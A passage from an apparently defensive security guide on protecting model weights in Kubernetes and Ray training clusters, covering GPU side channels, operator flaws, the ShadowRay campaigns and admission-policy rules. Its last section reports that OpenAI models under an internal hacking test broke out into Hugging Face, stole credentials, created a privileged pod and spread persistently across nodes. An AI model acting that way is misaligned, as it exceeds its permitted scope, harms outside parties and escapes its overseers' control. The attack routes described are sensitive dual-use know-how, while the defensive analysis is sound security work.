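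The method also suits inference servers better than research jobs. An inference server that a team installs from the same chart every time uses a stable set of fields. Researchers change their job specifications often, and the authors acknowledge that the filter may block unusual but legitimate work. The filter also permits any dangerous field that the chart uses. The proxy has to decrypt every request it checks, so an attacker who controlled it could read users' credentials. The authors suggest building the checks into the API server to reduce the delay, which would also remove this risk.

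### PAGE404 and leaks between partitions of one GPU

Some attacks don't show up in a job specification because they use hardware that two jobs share. PAGE404, the study by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, found leaks between GPU partitions. It assumed that the attacker and victim each had their own container and Multi-Instance GPU partition, and that the attacker had only an ordinary user's rights. A pod at the restricted level could meet these conditions.

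Researchers tested NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a processor and a GPU so that the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. After 256 reads, by default, the driver moves the data in use to the GPU's own memory. By measuring when data moved, they worked out that the chip has 256 counters, which all its partitions share. The partitions also share one driver, so activity in one can delay data moves in another.

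A program in one partition could use these delays to identify which of 20 language models its neighbour was running, with about 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 percent when the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's machines and tested it on another's. In a test with one small model and 20 prompts, they also estimated the number of tokens the model processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They could also tell ordinary processor workloads apart when the neighbour wasn't using the GPU.

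None of this reveals the neighbour's weights. The larger concern is that two cooperating programs can use the counters to send each other data. The researchers reached about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors, and 15,500 with about 5 percent. A job with the `weights` network label could use this channel to pass data to a job with the `general` label, and network policies would not cover the transfer. At the higher speed, Alice's 140-gigabyte model would take more than two years to send, her 500-megabyte adapter about three days, and a storage key less than a second.

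NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue. It described the leak as coarse and said that untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attacks don't depend on a shared NVLink connection. They suggest separate counters and a separate driver for each partition, which would require changes from NVIDIA.

Until then, administrators can avoid the problem by giving jobs that hold valuable weights a whole module and refusing their requests for partitions. Alice's pods take all eight GPUs on each node, so no other pod shares them. A small pod without a GPU could still share the node's CPUs, and the GH200 results suggest that this is not entirely safe either.

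Other studies that the researchers cite go further and alter GPU memory. They use Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly accesses some memory cells until bits in nearby cells change. Two 2026 papers report attacks that used it to corrupt the tables controlling which GPU memory a program may access, and so gained additional rights. Such attacks could threaten the weights when jobs share a GPU.

### How often attackers use these flaws

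The researchers chose their targets and worked on them until an attack succeeded, so the results show what an attacker could do, not how common such attacks are. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments were exposed to CVE-2025-23266, according to The Hacker News, but that figure doesn't measure attacks. In MITRE's entry for the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, but it made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details.

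## Surveys of published manifests, charts and operators

Many teams copy a project's sample manifest (a file that describes Kubernetes objects) or install a Helm chart instead of writing every line of a job specification themselves. They keep whatever settings the author left at the default. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured those defaults and examined the operators that act on users' objects. None reports a result for Kubeflow, KubeRay or Volcano, so their percentages describe Kubernetes projects in general.

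### What authors leave to the cluster

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KubeCap*, counted how often open-source projects set Linux capabilities. They combined two older collections with 102 repositories of their own, which they found by searching GitHub for "kubernetes helm" and leaving out archived projects and those with fewer than 20 stars. Of the 192 projects, 150 configured containers:

| Setting in at least one manifest | Projects | Share |
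|---|---|---|
| Any `securityContext` | 80 | 53% |
| Any capabilities | 38 | 25% |
| `drop: ["ALL"]` | 29 | 19% |

A project counts among the 29 if just one of its manifests hardens a container, so the share that hardens every container is probably lower. The 112 projects that never mention capabilities get the container runtime's default set.

Network settings show the same pattern. Bufalino and colleagues installed 287 Helm charts from six organisations, and 241 ran without an active network policy. Some of these charts contain a policy but leave it off. When the researchers reported this, some chart authors replied that users should write their own policies, because they are "so specific to each user". When the researchers switched on the policies in the 101 charts that had any, other pods could still reach misconfigured ports in 18 of them, in some cases because the policy selected pods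 on the host network, where it has no effect.

The argument is reasonable, since a chart's developers can't know which pods in someone else's cluster should connect to it. But it leaves the decision to whoever runs the cluster. If admission control requires a `default-deny` policy in every training namespace, that policy applies whether or not the chart includes its own.

Projects also tend to keep their security problems as they mature. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) ran three scanners on the early ("incubator") and stable versions of 73 charts from Helm's official repository. Maintainers had fixed 72 of 336 problems by the stable version and introduced 21 new ones. The paper also sorts about 2,600 Stack Overflow posts into five categories of error.

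| Category | Share of the posts | Fixed by the stable version |
|---|---|---|
| Access and privileges | 24% | 16% |
| Encryption and permission management | 20% | 17% |
| Image and network security | 19% | 24% |
| Filesystem configuration | 15% | 43% |
| Resource limits and health checks | 22% | 55% |

This is probably because a missing memory limit eventually crashes something and users complain, while an unnecessary privilege causes no visible fault. But Helm retired that chart repository in 2020, before Pod Security Admission existed, and newer charts may do better. In the KubeCap data, 24 percent of the newly collected projects drop all capabilities, compared with 13 percent in the larger of the two older collections, but the researchers chose the two groups in different ways.

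### What scanners and repair tools catch

Many teams run a scanner on their manifests before they write admission rules. Bufalino and colleagues tried eleven scanners on charts they had selected to cover every type of network problem on their list. No scanner recognised every type. Ten flagged host networking, but only four flagged missing network policies.

Some of the gaps arise because a scanner that reads only files can't see which ports a program opens. The researchers therefore installed each chart in an empty cluster and compared the open ports with the declared ones, repeating the test to catch ports that change at every start. They found 634 problems in 259 of the charts, including 188 cases of open ports that the chart didn't declare. The comparison of tools favours their own tool, because they wrote the list that it checks. About 8 percent of their first findings were false alarms,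 which they removed after a developer pointed them out.

Almost every scanner also missed label collisions, of which the researchers found 57. In Thanos, a monitoring system, two components shared the label that a Service (a stable address for a group of pods) used to select its pods, so an attacker in either one could have received requests meant for the other. Training clusters that tie network access to a label face a related problem, and a scanner that checks one object at a time won't find it.

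Ghorab and colleagues then tested whether language models can fix the problems that scanners find. They gave six models 13,495 problems from 10,000 configuration files, with more help in each round. In the last round they added Kubecurity, their own program, which corrects a file's structure against the official Kubernetes schemas before and after the model edits it.

| What the model received | Repaired by GPT-5.4, the best model | Range across all six |
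|---|---|---|
| The faulty file | 44% | 8–44% |
| The file and the type of error | 90% | 81–90% |
| The file, the type and a description | 91% | 82–91% |
| The same, with Kubecurity | 99% | 94–99% |

Most of the improvement comes from telling the model what is wrong, so the method depends on a scanner that has already found the problem. A repair counted as successful if the file matched the schema and the three scanners no longer reported problems, but nobody ran the repaired applications. A model can therefore pass this test by deleting a `hostPath` volume that the application needs. It also has no way to correct a `claimName` that points to the wrong team's checkpoint, because the file doesn't show who should be able to read which data. Even with Kubecurity, GPT-5.4 introduced 79 new problems.

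KubeCap, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, addresses a question that scanners skip: which capabilities does a program actually need? It works in four steps:

1. It turns the chart or template into complete manifests and finds the program that each container starts.
2. It traces which kernel calls that program can reach in its source code.
3. It matches the calls with rules that say which capability each one needs. A language model extracted these rules from the Linux kernel's code.
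4. It writes a new manifest that drops all capabilities and adds back those on the resulting list.

KubeCap removed an average of 55 percent of the capabilities from ten projects written in Go. Containers with the usual default set of 14 lost between six and ten. An Intel device plugin that ran in privileged mode went from 41 to six, although the researchers didn't report running it with only those six. They did run three repaired applications, and all of them worked.

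Two of those three show the limits of the method. In Amazon's network plugin for Kubernetes, KubeCap removed NET_RAW from the main container, but that container crashes unless it stays privileged, so the removal changes very little. Minibroker runs as an ordinary user and so probably needs no added capabilities, yet KubeCap kept eight for it. A pod that adds those eight would also fail the restricted level.

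The researchers checked 97 of the extracted rules by hand and found 77 valid. The tool also handles only Go, while training jobs mostly run Python with compiled libraries. For a job like Alice's, it is simpler to drop all privileges, run the job on a small model and see whether it fails.

### Operators that act outside the user's namespace

An operator can undo the separation between namespaces, because it often has permissions across the whole cluster. Suppose a custom resource has a field for a Secret in any namespace:

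```yaml
apiVersion: example.com/v1
kind: ModelServer
metadata: {name: demo, namespace: team-a}
spec:
  secretRef:
    name: storage-key
    namespace: team-b            # outside the submitter's namespace
```

Alice is allowed to create a ModelServer in `team-a`, so the API server accepts it. The operator then reads the Secret in `team-b` with its own permissions, which Alice doesn't have. Whether she gains anything depends on what the operator does with the Secret.

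Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Bulkhead*, looked for this flaw in the source code of 2,268 Go operators from GitHub. Their program followed data from the fields of a user's custom resource to the places where the operator picks a namespace or builds a cluster-wide object.

| What the user's object can influence | Operators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in other namespaces | 143 | 6.3% |
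| Cluster-wide objects | 122 | 5.4% |
| Both | 52 | 2.3% |

That makes 317 operators, or about one in seven. Secrets were the type most often exposed, with 102 operators letting a user's object choose a Secret in another namespace and 97 of those operators reading it. Another type, created by 33 operators, was the ClusterRoleBinding, a cluster-wide object that grants permissions throughout the cluster. If the binding names a service account in the user's namespace, anyone who can start pods there may be able to use those permissions.

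The researchers call these operators "potentially vulnerable" because their program reads code and doesn't attempt attacks. Some of the references may be harmless, for example if an administrator has given the operator permissions in only one namespace. Slides by Chen and colleagues for a 2026 conference list only eight confirmed cases, in software from Google, Red Hat, NVIDIA and others. Google's operator for Oracle databases let a user restore a database from a backup in another namespace. NVIDIA's operator is the closest of the eight to a training cluster because it runs AIStore, a storage system for AI data.

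GitLab's *CVE-2026-55225* (2026) describes a new case in Strimzi, an operator for the Kafka messaging system. When a user sets a documented field to make Strimzi watch a second namespace, Strimzi creates a role there with full access to Secrets and grants it to an account in the user's own namespace. The field works as designed, so a scanner that looks for mistakes in a manifest would have nothing to flag.

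Policy engines can have the same weakness. *CVE-2026-22039* (Oleyarsh, 2026) describes a flaw in Kyverno that let users who could create policies in one namespace read and change objects in others. People who submit jobs to a training cluster shouldn't be allowed to create such policies, even for their own namespace.

To stop these attacks, Chen and colleagues built admission webhooks that check whether the submitter already has permission to use the object that a custom resource names. In tests on six operators, the webhooks blocked every malicious request and added about four milliseconds. On a training cluster, though, submitters shouldn't be able to read Secrets at all, so this check would also refuse references to Secrets in their own namespace. A stricter and simpler rule avoids that, and it needs no separate service:

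```yaml
validations:
- message: "References must stay in this namespace."
  expression: >-
    object.spec.?secretRef.?namespace.orValue(request.namespace)
    == request.namespace
```

Each custom resource needs its own version of the rule, with one expression for every field that can name a namespace. The rule doesn't help if the operator creates a cluster-wide binding for every user, because there may be no field to check. Administrators can then withhold permission to create the custom resource, and can also limit the operator's own permissions to the namespaces it serves if the operator supports this.

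### When a finding leads to model weights

Most of what these studies count would not let a job read a checkpoint. On 10,000 configuration files from GitHub, Ghorab and colleagues found 14,375 distinct problems and rated only 1.5 percent of them as high severity. (Their text also says that nearly a quarter are severe, which doesn't match their own figures.) The few serious ones include privileged containers and `hostPath` mounts, which can open a node directly. The rest usually need something more:

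| Finding | How common | What else an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| No manifest drops all capabilities | 121 of 150 projects | A root container with a volume that holds other teams' checkpoints, or a flaw in the kernel |
| No active network policy | 241 of 287 charts | A way to read the weights, or a service that hands them out |
| Host networking | 11 findings in 287 charts | Unencrypted storage traffic, or a node role that can read the model bucket |
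| An operator acts on other namespaces | 195 of 2,268 operators | Permission to create the custom resource, and a Secret that opens the storage |
| An operator acts on cluster-wide objects | 174 of 2,268 operators | Permission to create the custom resource; the rest depends on the object |

An undeclared port can be harmless or serious, depending on the deployment. Wikimedia's charts leave many open ports undeclared on purpose, because Wikimedia's tools build network policies from the declared ports and block the rest. In Concourse, a tool that builds and tests software, undeclared ports on the coordinating pod gave access to the workers. Through those ports, Bufalino and colleagues could start containers and edit running jobs from any pod in the cluster.

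According to the vulnerability database GCVE, a missing network policy also left a flaw in the operator that Red Hat OpenShift AI uses to run Llama Stack, a set of services for applications built on language models. A user in one namespace could connect to another user's Llama Stack instance and potentially view or change sensitive data.

A job can reach model weights without producing a finding, for example by naming the `evaluator` account or a colleague's volume claim. The four studies couldn't count such cases because a public file doesn't show which account its author was supposed to use.

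### Training tools and private clusters

The samples probably contain little training software. KubeCap's ten test projects include none of the three training tools, and the paper doesn't name the other 140. Ghorab and colleagues kept only files that passed a check against the Kubernetes schemas, and their results cover only built-in types such as Pod and Job. They probably excluded RayClusters, which define their pod templates inside a custom resource. Bufalino and colleagues left out charts that need a particular cloud provider or special settings, and they tested the rest in a small virtual cluster, so their sample is unlikely to include GPU software.

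Of these surveys, the operator study is the most likely to have included KubeRay, Volcano and Kubeflow's training operators, since they are public Go projects. But the paper doesn't list its sample, and none of the eight confirmed cases concerns them. Administrators can check the operators they install by running the researchers' published detector on the source code.

Insinuator's *From Black Hat USA 2026 to ERNW Whitepaper 78* (2026), a post by two security researchers, reports that they demonstrated how to break the isolation between namespaces by attacking Kubeflow and two networking tools. The accompanying paper is relevant to administrators who rely on Kubeflow's profiles to keep teams' checkpoints apart.

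Private clusters may be configured better or worse than public files suggest. In the network study, every chart published for others to use had at least one problem, compared with 39 percent of the charts that Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintain for their own use. This suggests that people configure software more tightly when they run it themselves. Training clusters may still be worse, because RDMA and profiling jobs often request extra privileges.

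Public repositories also leave out most of what decides whether a job can reach model weights. They don't contain the cluster's admission policies, its users' permissions or its file server's settings, and they don't show which volume claims hold valuable models. A chart with ten users also counts the same as one with ten thousand.

An administrator can get better figures from their own cluster by setting the label `audit: restricted` on each training namespace. After a few weeks, the audit log shows which jobs request which privileges, and the administrator can ask the teams running those jobs whether they need the privileges.

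## Ray clusters: jobs that never pass through admission

Alice's RayCluster goes through admission control as one object and five pods. Once the pods are running, people send code directly to Ray, bypassing the Kubernetes API server. The code runs with the mounts, service account, devices and network label that admission approved for Alice, no matter who sent it.

### How work enters a running cluster

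Ray's head pod accepts work in several ways, each with its own default port:

| Way in | Port | What the caller sends |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs API | 8265 | A shell command, with optional files and packages to install first |
| Dashboard | 8265 | Requests from a browser or script, through the same web service as the Jobs API |
| Ray Client | 10001 | Python functions from a program running elsewhere, such as a notebook |
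| Direct connection | 6379 | Work from a Ray program, or a new worker that joins the cluster |

The Jobs API is easy to confuse with a RayJob, the Kubernetes custom resource, but only the RayJob passes through admission. Alibaba Cloud distinguishes the two in its security advice for Ray.

When a running job calls a Python function marked `@ray.remote`, Ray sends the call as a task to a process in any of the cluster's pods that has room for it. Tasks can start further tasks, so one job may run thousands of functions without creating a pod.

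Some side effects of submitting a Ray job do go through the Kubernetes API server. If Alice connects with `kubectl port-forward`, an admission rule can refuse the connection but can't inspect what she sends through it. With Ray's autoscaler on, a large job may also lead the operator to create more worker pods. Admission checks those pods and accepts them because they come from the template it approved before.

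Ray doesn't check the code either. According to Ray's security guide, anyone who can reach the dashboard, the Jobs API or Ray Client can run arbitrary code on the cluster, and Ray treats "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" alike. The guide also says Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other.

### A second user reads the same checkpoint

Suppose Bob works on another team and has no permissions in `team-a`. Alice's cluster has spare processors, so she gives him its token, and an administrator opens port 8265 to his notebook. Bob submits this script through the Jobs API:

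```python
import os, ray
ray.init()

@ray.remote                      # uses one CPU and no GPU
def look():
    return os.getuid(), os.listdir("/base")

print(ray.get(look.remote()))
```

The script starts in the head pod, which doesn't mount the checkpoint. But the head makes no CPUs available for tasks, so Ray sends `look` to a worker, which does mount it. Bob gets back the user ID 20017 and a list of the files in Alice's base model. He could read the files' contents the same way.

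| What Bob's code receives | Line in Alice's RayCluster |
|---|---|
| The base checkpoint, and write access to her results | `volumeMounts` |
| Files on shared storage that her team's user ID may open | `runAsUser: 20017` |
| Any storage that her account's cloud role can read | `serviceAccountName: finetune` |
| Network access to other jobs that hold weights | The `weights` label |
| GPUs and RDMA devices | `resources.limits` |

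Ray divides GPUs among tasks by setting an environment variable, which a task can change. Bob's processes may also share a container with Alice's. Both sets of processes run under the same user ID there, so file permissions don't separate them.

Every earlier admission policy worked correctly here. Alice had permission to run pods as `finetune`, and the pods had the right claim, user ID and label. None of the policies covers Bob, because he never sent Kubernetes a request. The Kubernetes audit log shows Alice creating a RayCluster and the operator creating its pods, but not Bob's script.

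### The disputed flaw and the first campaign

Researchers reported this as a flaw in 2023. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, scores it 9.8 out of 10 because a remote attacker can run code through the Jobs API without logging in. The entry is also marked "disputed". Ray's maintainers consider the report irrelevant because their documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks.

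Their argument is sound in that running submitted code is Ray's purpose. But it leaves users without a fixed version to install, and many put Ray on open networks anyway. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that their employer, Oligo, saw attackers using the flaw from late 2023. Oligo, which sells protection for running software, made the campaign public in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data from running AI workloads.

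The number of victims is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz put it at thousands of servers, while SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* mentions hundreds of clusters. Both could be right, because a cluster usually contains several servers.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign by different attackers, possibly active since September 2024. Oligo's scans found more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo confirmed that attackers had taken over a portion of the rest but didn't say how many.

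The attackers didn't need another flaw to spread within a cluster, because they could use Ray's scheduler to place a task on every machine, much as Alice would to prepare her workers. When a task failed, they used the error message in Ray's job log to correct the next attempt. They also used captured clusters to attack other Ray servers.

The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency, but they could reach much more. According to SecurityWeek, Oligo found cloud credentials, passwords for production databases and, on some clusters, companies' own models. One server held 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data. Neither account gives the number of models copied, but any of the attackers could have copied them because the code they were running had access to the files.

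The miners were hard to spot on Ray's dashboard. On one cluster with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, it showed zero GPU use while a hidden program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Comparing the processes on each GPU with the kubelet's device assignments wouldn't reveal the miners either, because the kubelet had assigned those GPUs to the pod. Unexpected outgoing connections are a better sign. The attackers' programs fetched updates from GitLab and later GitHub, and connected to a mining service. The `weights` network rules would have blocked those connections, but they wouldn't have stopped the attackers' code from running.

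### A browser as a way past the network boundary

A private network doesn't always keep outsiders away from Ray. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), a copy of the security advisory for CVE-2025-62593, describes an attack on developers who run Ray on their own computers. Ray tried to block browser requests by checking the sender description in each request, but Firefox and Safari let a web page change that description. By also using a trick that makes the browser treat an outside site as local, a malicious page or advertisement could run commands through the developer's Ray.

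According to the advisory, the browser can also relay the attack to Ray servers elsewhere on a private company network. This weakens the argument that Ray is safe on a trusted network, because trusted laptops also open untrusted web pages. Alice could be exposed even if she doesn't run Ray locally, because when she forwards port 8265 from her cluster to her laptop, her browser sees the cluster at the same address as a local Ray server. Neither the advisory nor Anyscale discusses this case, but the same attack seems possible.

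Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, fixed the flaw. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the vulnerability to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use and gave federal agencies until 20 August to act. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) confirmed for Anyscale that the listing was accurate and urged users to upgrade. CISA published no details of the attacks, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, so outsiders don't know who the victims were or whether they lost any models.

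Upgrading removes only this route. A cluster on 2.52.0 with default settings still accepts jobs from anyone who can connect to it. That default has its own vulnerability entry, Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351*.

### Token authentication

Since version 2.52.0, Ray can require a token, a shared password that accompanies every request. In August 2026, Saglam still described the feature as opt-in. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a single machine, but `ray start --head` still starts an open cluster, with a warning, if it finds no token. Version 2.61 is to require a token on every cluster unless someone sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`. Alice's cluster runs 2.56.1, so it needs the `mode: token` line in its specification.

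With that line, KubeRay gives each cluster its own token, as Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.5* explains, and Ray rejects jobs submitted without it. This check would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at the first step. A malicious web page can't read or guess the token.

The token does much less against colleagues:

- Everyone who has it has the same rights, and Ray can't tell their jobs apart. It would not have stopped Bob.
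- It doesn't expire while the cluster exists, so Alice can't take back Bob's access without restarting the cluster with a new token.
- It crosses the network unencrypted unless an administrator adds encryption. KubeRay 1.7 can set up encryption between Ray pods, but only as an alpha feature.
- Some connections inside a pod don't need it. Anyscale lists those to Ray's object store, the shared memory through which tasks exchange data. If Alice's tasks put weights there, other jobs in the same pod may be able to read them.

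Alice also needs to get the token, but the role recommended earlier doesn't let submitters read Secrets. An administrator can grant her read access by name to the one Secret that holds it.

KubeRay 1.6 and Ray 2.55.0 offer a better option for teams, `enableK8sTokenAuth`. Each person presents a Kubernetes service account token, and Ray checks whether that account has a permission called `ray:write` on the particular RayCluster. In Ray's example, an administrator grants it like this:

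```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata: {name: finetune-users, namespace: team-a}
rules:
- apiGroups: ["ray.io"]
  resources: ["rayclusters"]
  resourceNames: ["finetune"]
  verbs: ["ray:write"]
```

Bob would then have no access until someone bound this role to his account, and an administrator could revoke that access without restarting the cluster. A role that grants all verbs (`*`) on RayClusters includes `ray:write`, so administrators should look for such roles first. Ray also has to check each caller with the Kubernetes API, so its pods probably need an API token that the earlier identity policy blocks. The permission still covers the whole cluster, so Bob can either run code with access to everything Alice's pods can reach or run nothing.

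### One cluster for each job

Ray's security guide recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation. Then the pods need only the claims and cloud role of one job, and the person admission checked is the person whose code runs. A RayJob automates this. It starts a cluster, runs one command and can delete the cluster afterwards:

```yaml
apiVersion: ray.io/v1
kind: RayJob
metadata: {name: finetune, namespace: team-a}
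spec:
  entrypoint: python /opt/train.py
  submissionMode: SidecarMode      # submits from inside the head pod
  shutdownAfterJobFinishes: true
  rayClusterSpec:
    # the lines under `spec` in Alice's RayCluster
```

The API server now receives Alice's command together with her name, so the audit log can connect them. Administrators need three checks on the object besides those on its templates:

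```yaml
validations:
- message: "A RayJob must start its own cluster and delete it afterwards."
  expression: >-
    !has(object.spec.clusterSelector)
    && object.spec.?shutdownAfterJobFinishes.orValue(false)
    && object.spec.?submissionMode.orValue('') != 'InteractiveMode'
```

`clusterSelector` would send the job to an existing cluster. Without `shutdownAfterJobFinishes`, the cluster may stay up with the checkpoint mounted. In interactive mode, the work doesn't start until a person submits it.

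Recording a RayJob's command is more useful than filtering on it, because the script it runs can change and the RayJob can also specify packages to install first. While the job runs, the cluster's Jobs API is as open as any other Ray cluster's, so the cluster still needs a token and network rules.

Separate clusters also add startup delay, because each one has to start its pods, fetch images and load the checkpoint. That is acceptable for a two-day training run but irritating for a test that takes a minute. Researchers who want a standing cluster can have one that mounts only public data and runs under a low-privilege account, so that sharing it gives nobody access to valuable weights.

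### Network rules around the head

Saglam advises drawing the network boundary tightly, because every machine inside it can in effect submit work. The `weights-peers` policy from the network section draws it too widely for Ray, because any job in `team-a` with the `weights` label could submit work to Alice's head pod. An administrator can exclude Ray pods from that policy and give each Ray cluster its own:

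```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: {name: ray-finetune, namespace: team-a}
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {ray.io/cluster: finetune}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {ray.io/cluster: finetune}
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchExpressions:
        - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
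          operator: In
          values: [kuberay-system, ray-proxy]
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8265}
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {ray.io/cluster: finetune}
  # add the DNS rule from weights-peers
```

KubeRay puts the `ray.io/cluster` label on its pods. The policy covers the workers as well as the head, because each worker also runs a Ray service that accepts jobs. Only the operator, which tracks the progress of RayJobs, and a proxy for submissions can reach port 8265.

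A submitter could write Alice's label on a pod of their own, so the policy on pods needs another rule:

```yaml
- message: "This label must name the pod's own Ray cluster."
  expression: >-
    !('ray.io/cluster' in object.metadata.?labels.orValue({}))
    || object.metadata.?ownerReferences.orValue([]).exists(o,
    o.kind == 'RayCluster'
    && o.name == object.metadata.labels['ray.io/cluster'])
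```

A RayJob's cluster gets a new name each time, so a fixed network policy won't match it. KubeRay's `networkPolicy` field avoids this problem, but an admission rule then has to compare the field's contents with approved values.

Admission can't inspect Ray jobs, but it can stop a RayCluster from opening its dashboard to the internet. These checks belong in the RayCluster policy:

```yaml
- message: "Ray clusters must use token authentication."
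  expression: "object.spec.?authOptions.?mode.orValue('') == 'token'"
- message: "The Ray dashboard must stay inside the cluster."
  expression: >-
    !object.spec.headGroupSpec.?enableIngress.orValue(false)
    && !has(object.spec.headGroupSpec.headService)
    && object.spec.headGroupSpec.?serviceType.orValue('ClusterIP')
    == 'ClusterIP'
```

Submitters could still expose the head by creating a Service or an Ingress (an object that publishes a service outside the cluster), so their role should not allow them to create either. It should also exclude `pods/portforward`, because forwarded connections usually bypass network policies.

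### A proxy that checks submissions

Where people do share a Ray cluster, a proxy in front of port 8265 can do some of what admission control does for pods. It identifies the user, checks whether they may use the cluster, records the command and packages, and forwards the request with the cluster's token. Red Hat builds network isolation, authentication and access control into every Ray cluster on OpenShift AI 3.0, so administrators there don't have to put them together themselves.

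The proxy should forward only job submissions and the dashboard pages that people need. It can't usefully filter Ray Client, which sends serialized Python functions instead of a readable command. Even for ordinary jobs, it can read the command but not the tasks the command starts, so it can refuse Bob but can't stop an approved user's script from opening `/base`.

The proxy also becomes a target, because anyone who takes over a proxy that holds the tokens of all Ray clusters can run code in any of them. KubeRay's History Server, which shows the dashboards of past and running clusters, needs similar access to Secrets when it connects to clusters that use tokens. Both should run in a namespace where only administrators can create pods, and should be able to read only the token Secrets they use.

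## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test of missing admission rules

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI later confirmed this in a technical report. Unlike the ShadowRay attackers, the models moved through Kubernetes itself, and Hugging Face published which of its settings had helped them.

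Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July, eleven days after the company's first disclosure. Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruder spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells tools for managing credentials, counts only 271 actions in the phases that reached the internal systems. Five weaknesses mattered most in those phases:

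| Weakness | Admission rule from earlier sections | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|
| A data-processing pod held secrets and an API token | The rules on Secrets and token mounting, in part | Short-lived credentials with few rights |
| Pods could get the node's cloud role | None directly; requiring `default-deny` helps | Metadata settings on each node |
| A storage driver could create pods in any namespace | Only approved controllers may create pods | A narrower role for the driver |
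| Nothing refused privileged or `hostPath` pods | Baseline level | Coverage of every namespace |
| Several clusters shared one administrator credential | None | A separate, limited credential for each cluster |

### Secrets in the data-processing pod

The intruder uploaded a dataset with a malicious configuration. When a Hugging Face worker processed it, the worker read files from its own container and returned their contents, including its environment variables. According to Delinea, these held AWS keys and a fixed password for an internal database. This step didn't run any of the intruder's code, but a second flaw in the same pipeline later let the intruder run code. An image check would have accepted the worker because it was running Hugging Face's own program.

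The storage policy would have rejected this pod if the password came from a Secret, but it doesn't check for passwords typed directly into the specification. The worker presumably needed the database, so an administrator would have had to make an exception or change how it logged in. A cloud role linked to the worker's service account would have been safer than the AWS keys. The intruder could still have used that role while it controlled the pod, but would have had only temporary credentials.

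The worker also had a Kubernetes API token, which the intruder used to start probing the cluster. The identity policy requires `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, so it would have refused the pod. That would probably only have delayed the intruder, who soon got a more powerful identity from the node.

### A node role that pods could use

The intruder got credentials for the node's AWS role from the cloud's metadata service. EKS maps that role to the node's identity in the cluster, so the intruder could call the Kubernetes API as the node.

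The worker's specification didn't request this access, so no rule that checks its fields could have blocked it. The metadata settings recommended earlier for each node would normally have blocked it, as would a `default-deny` network policy, which an admission rule can require.

The intruder then used the node's identity to get tokens for the storage driver's service accounts, through the same API that a kubelet uses to request tokens for the pods on its node. The tokens were valid for 24 hours.

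Kubernetes 1.33 limits which tokens a node may request, but trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* concludes that this limit would very likely not have stopped the request. The limit restricts a token's audience, and almost every pod already has a token whose audience is the Kubernetes API. An admission rule can also check token requests, but it has to accept those for driver pods on the requesting node, because the pods need the tokens to work. Limiting what the driver's account may do is more practical.

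### The storage driver and the privileged pod

The driver's account had permission to create pods in every namespace. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the intruder created a privileged pod at 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July and mounted the node's file system in it, which gave the intruder root on the node. It then spread to eleven nodes using a set of processes that restarted themselves, so deleting pods would not have been enough to remove it.

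Hugging Face acknowledged that it had no admission policy against privileged or `hostPath` pods. The baseline level would have refused the pod for either setting, but only in namespaces that enforced it. Labeling only the data-processing namespace would not have been enough, because the driver's account could create pods in other namespaces.

Storage drivers often need a privileged namespace, so even with baseline everywhere else, the intruder could have tried the driver's own. An administrator can narrow this gap with a rule on who may request pods with host access. System pods with host access usually belong to DaemonSets, objects that run a copy of a pod on each node, and the DaemonSet controller creates them. In a policy on pod creation for the system namespaces, the rule could look like this:

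```yaml
validations:
- message: "Only the DaemonSet controller may create host-access pods."
  expression: >-
    request.userInfo.username ==
    'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:daemon-set-controller'
    || (object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v, !has(v.hostPath))
    && (object.spec.containers
    + object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])).all(c,
    !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false)))
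```

The API server would then have refused the intruder's pod in these namespaces, because the request came from the storage driver's account. On some clusters, the rule must also allow other accounts, such as operators that create driver pods directly or kubelets that register static pods. The rule doesn't help if the stolen account can create DaemonSets.

Narrowing the driver's role would have worked in every namespace. A driver that only attaches storage does not need to create pods, and one that starts helper pods can be limited to creating them in a single namespace.

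### One credential for several clusters

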